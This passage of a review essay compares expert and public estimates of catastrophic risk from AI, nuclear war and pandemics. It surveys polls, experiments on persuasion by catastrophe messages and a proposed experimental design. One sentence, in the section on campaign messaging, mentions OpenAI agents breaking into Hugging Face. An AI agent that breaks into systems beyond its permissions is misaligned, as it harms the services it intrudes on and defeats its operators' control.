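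*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming estimates. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in three rounds. Between rounds, they could see each other's reasons and revise their answers (the Delphi method). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

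Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" much more broadly than the tournament did, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. The tournament's death threshold was about 800 times higher, and Hurricane Katrina would have met the Saeri definition on cost alone. Their 21.5% is therefore not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13%, which covers only events that would be the worst in recorded history. The experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

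The most recent survey asked researchers about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. As the sceptics of 2023 pointed out, a researcher could hold that view whether they put the chance of disaster at 20% or at 1%, so the result doesn't show that most researchers expect a disaster.

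## How does the public rank AI against nuclear war and pandemics?

When pollsters ask people to choose the likeliest causes of human extinction, nuclear war gets far more votes than pandemics, and pandemics get more than AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament ranked AI first, nuclear weapons second and pathogens third. But when pollsters ask about AI alone, most Americans now say they worry that it could threaten human survival. Much of the difference between these polls comes from the question format.

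### Polls that list the threats together

The polling company YouGov has asked Britons several times since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. In January 2022, 43% of the 1,747 adults surveyed picked nuclear war, 30% a pandemic and 7% "robots / artificial intelligence" (YouGov, 2022). AI tied with solar flares, and more than twice as many people picked the bees dying out. Nuclear war rose to 61% soon afterwards, when Russia invaded Ukraine, according to YouGov. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* reported that AI reached 17% in 2023.

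YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) reports a survey that gave 1,101 Americans a similar list in September 2025. AI got 12%, slightly less than a religious apocalypse (14%). The survey took place days after a predicted date for the Rapture and opened with questions about God and the Bible, which may have raised the figure for the religious apocalypse.

Other pollsters have used different methods. In September 2023, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 3,242 Americans to choose the single most concerning threat to humanity (El Baz and Park, *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*). Elsey and Moss, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). In April 2023, YouGov had 1,000 Americans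 rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time.

| Survey | What people did | Nuclear | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, January 2022 | Picked up to three | 43% | 30% | 7% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Picked up to three | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| YouGov, US, September 2025 | Picked up to three | 51% | 26% | 12% |
| El Baz and Park, US, September 2023 | Picked one | 37% | 16% | 14% |
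| Elsey and Moss, Britain, summer 2024 | Wrote down three | 42% | 37% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated each one (% at least somewhat concerned) | 66% | 53% | 46% |

The order is the same every time, but the gaps vary a lot. AI gets about a sixth as many votes as nuclear war in the first row and more than two-thirds as many in the last.

The Elders' *Existential threats* doesn't really belong on this list, though it is sometimes included. In August 2024 the Elders, a group of former world leaders, had pollsters question 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Of these, 71% considered pandemics a significant threat and 60% said the same of AI. The survey asked a different question about nuclear weapons, which 58% thought were a source of insecurity, so the results don't show that people fear AI more than nuclear war. A "significant threat" also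 need not be a threat to the species. In the same survey, 81% were worried about automation taking jobs and 80% about cyberattacks that use AI.

No poll from 2026 seems to rank the three as causes of extinction. The closest is the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries in November 2025 about 32 risks to their own country. In the G7 countries, AI had risen 12 places since 2021, a future pandemic had fallen 18, and the use of nuclear weapons by an aggressor had returned to its 2021 rank. The index combines how severe people think a risk is, how soon they expect it and how well prepared they feel, so a risk can rise in the ranking without anyone thinking it could end humanity. The fall for pandemics is unsurprising because the 2021 survey took place during one.

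The newest comparable figures on extinction are from September 2025, before a year in which concern about AI was much in the news. AI's share would have had to more than double since then to match that of pandemics, and more than quadruple to match that of nuclear war. It is quite possible that AI has matched pandemics by now, because its share in Britain more than doubled between early 2022 and 2023.

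### Polls that ask only about AI

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September 2026, after a series of public warnings from people in the industry. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

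These are much higher than earlier figures. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and a separate YouGov poll of 20,810 people that month got the same figure. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. Only the 2023 and 2024 figures come from the same company asking nearly the same question, so the later rise is harder to measure than the fall. More people will say they are concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race, because the first is a weaker statement. Concern has very likely risen since 2024, but we can't tell from these polls whether it has doubled.

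Most people also want AI companies to go more slowly. In October, 64% of Americans told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)). In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed progress. Someone could give all three answers because they worry about losing their job, without fearing extinction.

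Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. More people chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). The 73% therefore can't be counted as believers in an AI takeover, since many of them may have been thinking of a dictator or a terrorist using AI.

The 33% also doesn't measure how many people believe autonomous AI is a threat, because respondents had to choose between answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. If both polls are right, a fair number of people worry about autonomous AI but worry more about other people.

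### Why AI does badly in lists

Asking people to list their top three fears shows the order of those fears but not their size. Suppose a woman gives nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity, climate change 8%, a pandemic 6% and AI 5%. She is worried about AI and would say so if asked, but AI isn't in her top three. If everyone thought as she does, 0% of people would list AI, but close to 100% would say they were worried about it when asked directly.

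In YouGov's January 2022 survey of Britons, 7% picked AI as one of their top three likely causes of human extinction, but six times as many (43%) said the government should be making realistic contingency plans for it. The two figures were 43% and 79% for nuclear war, and 30% and 84% for a pandemic. The same people answered both questions in the same week, so neither the news nor the choice of sample can explain the gap. It is easy to agree to a contingency plan, though, and 15% wanted one for an alien invasion and 20% for a religious apocalypse. YouGov points out that support for AI contingency plans had risen from 27% in 2016, and no other threat had risen as much. The top-three question alone would have shown little change, with AI rising from 5% to 7% over the same period.

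Party differences in the American polls give another view of the same effect. In the Chicago Council's 2023 survey, Republicans were three times as likely as Democrats to name AI as the most concerning threat (22% against 7%), and nearly twice as likely to name nuclear war (50% against 27%). One might conclude that Republicans were more frightened of both. But half of the Democrats had picked climate change, compared with 9% of Republicans, which left far fewer Democrats to pick anything else. Leaving out everyone who chose climate change gives

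$$\frac{27}{50} = 54\% \text{ of Democrats}, \qquad \frac{50}{91} \approx 55\% \text{ of Republicans}$$

for nuclear war, so that gap disappears completely. For AI the same calculation gives 14% and 24%. The gap shrinks but doesn't close.

When pollsters asked about AI risk directly in 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, the reverse of the 2023 result. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Some of this reversal may be a real change of opinion over three years, during which Trump, as president, played down the danger. Even so, the 2023 list doesn't show that Democrats weren't worried. Elsey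 and Moss suspected a similar effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to mention AI. Those voters seldom mentioned climate change, which left them room to name another threat.

AI did even worse when people had to think of the threats themselves, so the limited number of answers they could give doesn't fully explain its low ranking. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 9% of respondents wrote down AI, while 17% of YouGov's respondents had picked it from a list the year before. The shares for climate change and pandemics rose, probably because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents had picked about two on average. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too.

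Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons why it didn't, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of the idea until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that it sounds silly, and feel free to say it once a pollster lists it. The second explanation is less convincing because YouGov's lists also include an alien invasion and, in 2025, a zombie apocalypse, which may not make AI look like a more serious answer. Interest may also have faded by the summer of 2024, since the 17% dates from 2023, when there was a burst of headlines about AI and extinction.

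Nuclear war also scored lower unprompted (42%) than prompted (55%), but for a different reason. Many people wrote "war" or "world war" without mentioning nuclear weapons, and Elsey and Moss counted those answers separately. With the two categories combined, 75% of people named war or weapons of mass destruction. Polls that list threats have a related problem with AI, which no pollster seems to have dealt with. Someone who fears that a faulty AI system will start a nuclear war will probably tick "nuclear war", so lists tend to miss scenarios in which AI makes an older threat worse.

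Direct questions can overstate concern, because naming a threat can create some of the concern that the pollster then measures. At the start of YouGov's April 2023 survey, before any cause was mentioned, 43% of people said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the human race ending, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, but the later questions may have reminded people of dangers they had overlooked when they answered the general one. Either way, the 46% who were concerned about AI include some people who weren't worried about extinction when the survey began.

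YouGov checked one possible source of bias. Its larger poll that month had asked about AI and extinction after mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", while the smaller one left that phrase until later and listed eight other threats alongside AI. Concern was 46% in both polls. This suggests that the level of concern people report when asked directly is fairly stable, at least under changes of that kind.

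None of these pollsters randomly assigned people to either a list or a direct question in the same week, which would have allowed a much cleaner comparison. We therefore know that limited space on a list must push AI down, but we can only guess how much of the gap it explains.

### Percentages and odds

Rethink Priorities had also asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Taken literally, the median would mean that the public thinks extinction from AI is five times as likely as the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament did.

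There is good reason not to take the 15% figure literally. In the public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament, asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by about six orders of magnitude. That would turn 15% into roughly one in seven million. No other result in this area shows nearly as large a difference, and the estimates of sceptical and worried experts differ by a factor of a few hundred at most.

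Readers and a member of the institute's staff tried to explain the tournament's results in an online discussion. One reader thought the cause was anchoring, in which people stay close to whatever numbers the question brings to mind. On this view, someone asked for a percentage thinks of numbers from 1 to 99. People also usually see percentages used for things like elections, and odds for things like winning the lottery. So a person who means only "possible, but extremely unlikely" might write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in ten million when asked for odds, and mean the same thing by both.

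The staff member, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably been smaller among the tournament's own participants. Another commenter suspected that the examples of very unlikely events mattered more than the odds format, and proposed an experiment to separate the two. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning, and the other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a coin landing on tails. Until someone runs this experiment, we can't say whether the format or the examples caused the effect.

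Whatever the cause, the public's estimates of extinction risk mean very little, because numbers that move a millionfold with a change of format can't be measuring belief. Rankings should be more reliable, because a format that shrinks every estimate by the same factor doesn't change their order. Uniform shrinkage is an assumption, but the surveys in the table used three or four different methods, and respondents always ranked nuclear war above pandemics and pandemics above AI.

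### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic studied why the public and experts disagree about which things are dangerous. He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on many characteristics, and found two main groups of characteristics that went together. The first, dread, covers hazards that feel uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists or slow to show their effects. People's views of how risky a hazard was, and how much the government should do about it, depended mostly on dread.

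Nuclear war is about as dreadful as a hazard can be, but it is fairly familiar, since people have known for 80 years what the weapons do. Pandemics are deadly and now thoroughly familiar. An AI takeover would rank high on both dread and unfamiliarity, because it is by definition uncontrollable and nobody has ever seen one. These comparisons are judgements, since none of these polls measured dread or unfamiliarity.

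The theory of dread describes some of the results quite well. Despite COVID-19, the share of Britons who chose a pandemic when asked what might end humanity barely moved, from 27% in 2016 to 30% in 2022, while support for government contingency plans rose by 11 points. In the Elders' survey, 68% thought that the lessons of COVID-19 had prepared the world for the next pandemic. People seem to have concluded that pandemics are serious but controllable, which would mean less dread. But they may instead doubt that the next pandemic will end humanity because COVID-19 didn't, which is a good reason that has nothing to do with dread.

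Slovic's dimensions explain AI's position less well. If AI is both dreadful and unfamiliar, his work would lead us to expect it near the top of the public's list, and it isn't. Unfamiliarity might keep AI off the list by making it slow to come to mind, but that is a claim about memory, and it contradicts Slovic's view that unfamiliarity makes a risk seem greater.

There is also some evidence that people don't fear AI simply because it is unfamiliar. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Heavy users of AI were about as worried about nuclear weapons as people who never used it (70% against 69%), so they aren't simply more anxious about everything.

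Age may account for part of this. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65, and younger adults are presumably also more likely to use AI. Concern about nuclear weapons did not differ by age. Someone can also use a chatbot every day without knowing what losing control of AI would involve, so familiarity with the technology isn't quite the familiarity that Slovic meant. I don't expect better education about AI to calm people, but these surveys can't show that it would alarm them.

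### Beliefs about the end of the world

Some people think the end is coming anyway, and this affects how they see every threat. Matthew Billet, a social psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and three colleagues studied such beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). After six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, they ran a preregistered main study of 1,409 people from several religious backgrounds and none. About a third of Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime.

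That is far more than the 9% of Britons who told YouGov in 2022 that an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, but people mean different things by "the end of the world". Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that ends in utopia. In YouGov's 2025 survey, only 14% of Americans expected the end predicted in the Book of Revelation to come in their lifetime.

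Billet and his colleagues asked respondents how near the end of the world felt, whether people or God would bring it about, how much control they personally had over it, and whether it would be a good thing. Those who expected it in their lifetime considered global risks more severe, feared them more and were more willing to support action that required sacrifice. Those who believed God would bring it about were less willing to support such action. Polls that ask only about concern will therefore miss differences in what people want done, even among those equally convinced that disaster is near.

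The study found that these beliefs and attitudes go together, but it can't establish that the beliefs come first. Reading a lot about AI or nuclear war may have led some people to expect the end of the world. The study also can't explain why people fear nuclear war more than AI, partly because the researchers grouped each risk with others. Nuclear war shared a category with the collapse of nation states, pandemics with the erosion of social cohesion, and AI with disinformation. A high score for the technological category might therefore come from people worried about disinformation.

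An expectation of doom should raise concern about all the threats together, much as the tournament's forecasters tended to rate all three risks high or all three low. This may help explain why some people worry more than others, but it doesn't explain how people rank the threats.

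## Do scenarios and arguments about AI catastrophe change minds when tested?

Reading or hearing about AI catastrophe usually makes people somewhat more worried, at least for the next few minutes. In the tests that asked for a probability, the average estimate rose by about one to eleven percentage points. Researchers didn't measure again later, so nobody knows whether the change lasts a week. They also haven't compared a detailed AI scenario with an equally detailed nuclear or pandemic one.

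### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

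In both surveys, people chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which is about the smallest move it could make, because the ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

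People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections. That is possible, but the fall in the last row comes from only two people. The pattern in the other three rows is more reliable. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more.

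Confidence also rose, most among people who had heard only a little about the subject before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But one would also expect confidence to rise if people had just heard a good speaker and didn't yet know the subject well enough to argue with him.

The audience was also very unusual, since 93% agreed before the talk with the 2023 statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question twice with the speaker in the room. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than the rest, the average rise is too high. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both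 the book and the study, although the answers were anonymous and the paper acknowledges most of these limits. His talk presented the general case, so the results don't show whether a story like that of Sable, the escaped AI in the book, would have worked better.

### Articles, videos and short arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch non-profit that criticised RAND's extinction study, ran two larger tests on people who had not chosen to attend an event. Alexia Georgiadis (2023) describes the first in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. In December 2022, 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands each read one article or watched one video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. Georgiadis didn't check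 how long the effect lasted, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

In April 2023 the Observatory showed seven more news items to 350 Americans, 50 per item. Its follow-up report gives average increases of 4 to 11 points, again measured only in the short term. The report suggests that items from trusted outlets work better, since Fox News was the least trusted and mostly produced small effects. But the largest increase, which followed Yudkowsky's demand to shut down AI development, and one of the smallest both came from articles in *Time*. Outlet, length, author and argument all varied between items, so groups of 50 can't show which of them mattered.

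Neither test had a control group. The Observatory also counted people as more "aware" if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction than they had before, or named it for the first time. In the first test, 40% did so on average. People who ranked AI lower were counted as unchanged, so random changes in answers could raise the total but not lower it.

Random answers are a problem when testing these arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a test by AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It showed Americans one of ten short arguments that AI is an existential risk or, as a control, a statement that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate of the danger afterwards, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise for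 the ten real arguments was about 1.3 points.

Readers rated the music text the third most compelling of the eleven, and it raised their estimates more than two of the real arguments did. With only about 45 readers for each text, the ranking is very uncertain. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did somewhat better than arguments about AI as a new kind of agent. This counts slightly against takeover stories, but the difference could easily be chance.

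An appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive argument tested, which is surprising because the 2023 statement relied on little else. One reader of the results offered a good explanation. The text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, but the participants' average estimate started at 24%, so many of them were learning that experts were less worried than they were.

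In a small first round, AI Impacts also listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. Estimates rose overall when AI Impacts removed the counterarguments. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them. Reactions to a single unanswered argument are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a real debate, where somebody usually replies.

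### Tone and wording

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports a better-designed test, done for a master's degree at Oxford. The test randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the danger, and one began with fear and ended with hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers calling the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

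The frightening article was no better than the others at winning support for regulation. All three articles made people more likely to want a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised support slightly more, but the difference could have been chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible, and they supported regulation more when they thought it would work. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles may have produced the results. People answered straight after reading.

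Critics often complain that describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", exaggerates what it can do. In a more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans articles with and without such language and found little or no difference in their views afterwards. They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks, to check whether a single session could change people's views at all.

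After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on the most relevant question here, whether humans might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues worded their questions about this differently before and after the reading, so the change in wording could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. They also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, which makes this part of the study weaker than the randomised comparison of wording.

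### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction don't mobilise the public, whereas harms close to home do. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and take less interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives.

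They use "concrete" to mean close to everyday life, such as a parent losing a job or a teenager growing dependent on a chatbot, rather than detailed. They cite *AI 2027* as an example of material the public finds unrealistic, although its dates, named models and committee votes make it about as detailed as a takeover story can be. So their paper isn't evidence that detailed scenarios are more persuasive than abstract ones, or less.

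In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

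This method ranks messages reliably, but only relative to each other. As with polls that list several threats, a message can come last and still worry everyone who reads it. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their beliefs or actually signed a petition. Their focus groups also didn't entirely support the ranking. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected the problem with politics.

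The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper is openly about how to build public pressure for AI regulation. They therefore have good reason to find out what works, but also an interest in getting a result that a campaign can use. They have no obvious motive to play down extinction, since they say early warnings about it moved them to act. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce the larger dangers. They admit that it might instead lead only to age limits for chatbots, and that they have no direct experimental evidence that their three psychological reasons apply to AI.

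Campaigners may be able to combine present harms and future catastrophe in one message. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI to separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a sequence that worked with all the groups began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and then turned to future catastrophe. The study had no random assignment, so it is weak evidence that the order of the topics made the difference.

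### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Other critics object to catastrophe stories even if they do persuade people. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI going rogue?*, based on a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and argued that such speculation gets in the way of regulating the harms AI already causes.

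*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) suggests a motive for AI executives' warnings of catastrophe. Tobacco companies used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives have found a better tactic in pointing to an enormous future danger while politicians are discussing present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. His evidence is mostly about timing. Elon Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023 but did not pause their own work. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves.

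That sequence is suspicious but doesn't show that the warnings caused the leniency. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, which is that ChatGPT's success attracted both the investment and the worry. The warnings have also led to proposals that would have cost the industry money. Bareis and colleagues describe a Californian bill, drafted with help from the Center for AI Safety, that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable for harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A warning can also be true even if a company benefits from it.

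Part of the objection is a testable claim about ordinary people's attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, on one of three topics: AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

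The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for present harm also rose. The one worrying result came in the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was borderline significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments. In the third and largest experiment, their ratings were slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been chance.

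People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whether or not they saw the headlines. Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or" (*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

This is the strongest experiment on AI risk messages so far, and it is good evidence that frightened readers don't forget about bias and job losses. It doesn't settle how a parliament would respond, because survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while a committee with limited time has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that the result leaves open the effects on funding and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also much less exposure than three years of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up.

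### The experiment nobody has run

None of this shows whether a detailed AI scenario persuades people more than an abstract argument does. The closest test was a small pilot study by Noah Wilson. Each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, was given one of four short texts: a summary of expert views, an argument about machines that take their goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story of gradual loss of control. The story increased concern the most, with an average score of 1.88, compared with 1.24 for the argument about goals.

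The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant ($p = 0.18$). Wilson reports a moderate impact on concern, based on an effect size of 0.228, but that number measures how much the four groups differed from one another, not how much reading a text changed people's minds. Four groups of 25 would typically produce a figure of around 0.17 by chance. Wilson also asked readers afterwards whether the text had made them more concerned, which encourages them to say yes.

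Field tested both a vivid scenario and a sober argument on AI experts, but the test was too small to show which is more persuasive. Laboratory work on imagination and causal detail gives some reason to expect the scenario to persuade the public more. Forecasters who argued about AI for months barely changed their minds, which is a reason to expect little effect from either form on people who already have a firm view.

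There is even less evidence on how the three threats compare. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect a nuclear story to be more persuasive than an AI one, because it has real precedents. Their ranking is consistent with this, since messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction beat messages about existential risk. But those were short messages about AI, and the test included none about nuclear war or pandemics apart from AI.

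A proper experiment would need seven groups. For each of AI takeover, nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, one group would read a story with specific dates and another would read a general argument about the same danger. The seventh group would read something unrelated. The six texts about these threats should be equally long and easy to read, and should end in the same outcome, since a story in which everyone dies isn't comparable with one that ends in a famine. Outlines like those already in print would be enough, with no technical detail about weapons. Each text should have versions by several writers, because otherwise one good writer could make a whole format look persuasive.

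It would have to be much bigger than the pilot. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which compared ways of making distant policy risks feel close, is a useful model for the size. It aimed for 300 people in each group, which follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

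people, and a $d$ of 0.23 gives 297. But to find out whether detail helps an AI scenario *more than it helps a nuclear one*, researchers have to compare two differences. Four groups then contribute random error instead of two, and each has to be twice as large. That means about 600 people per group and 4,200 altogether, slightly fewer than in Hoes and Gilardi's last experiment. If a third of them failed to return for a second survey a month later, the researchers would have to start with 6,300. At the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each participant, the first session would cost a little over $100,000.

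After the reading, all participants would estimate the probability of each of the three threats, with half answering in percentages and half in odds, and divide a fixed sum of money among the threats. Asking only then would avoid hinting at the answer the researchers hoped for, and the control group would show what people think without any text. The nuclear story might raise estimates less than the AI story only because people had heard it before, so the final estimates matter as well as the increases.

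Researchers could also test whether readers can tell a good scenario from a bad one by giving three more groups the same three stories with one essential step broken in each. In the nuclear story, for example, the smoke would stay below the rain clouds and the world would freeze anyway. If these readers were just as convinced as the others, a scenario's success with the public would be very weak evidence of its quality. The researchers would then have to tell them about the mistake, and could check a month later whether the correction had made any difference.

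## Have stories or real events done more to raise concern?

On the whole, real events have changed public opinion more than stories have. Stories have had their clearest effects on a few powerful people, who usually drew conclusions that fit their existing beliefs. This evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment, because events and stories tend to come at the same time. But it covers months and years, whereas the experiments on AI messages covered minutes.

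### A film that 100 million people watched

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States, set largely in Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people watched it, making it the most-watched television film ever, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Both sides of the argument about nuclear weapons expected it to change minds. Campaigners for a "freeze", in which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties and vigils, while conservatives predicted hysteria. Some doctors cleared their appointments for the next day to help distressed viewers, but the telephone hotlines received few calls.

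Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed scores of studies of the film. For a few weeks people thought about nuclear war more, and they pictured it more bleakly, with less food and medical care, fewer survivors and less hope of rebuilding the country. But researchers repeatedly found no change in people's views on arms control or defence spending. According to Fiske's summary, people also didn't think nuclear war was any more likely.

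Some of these opinions were already widespread, so a film showing that nuclear war would be terrible could do little to change them. About 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, and about 70% rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. In one survey in Pittsburgh, people put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film *The Day After* on the same evening, which left almost no time for other news to affect their answers. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or armaments. The one surprise was that people rallied behind President Ronald Reagan, whose policies many of the campaigners opposed. This may be partly because his secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the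 film and said that preventing such a war was already American policy.

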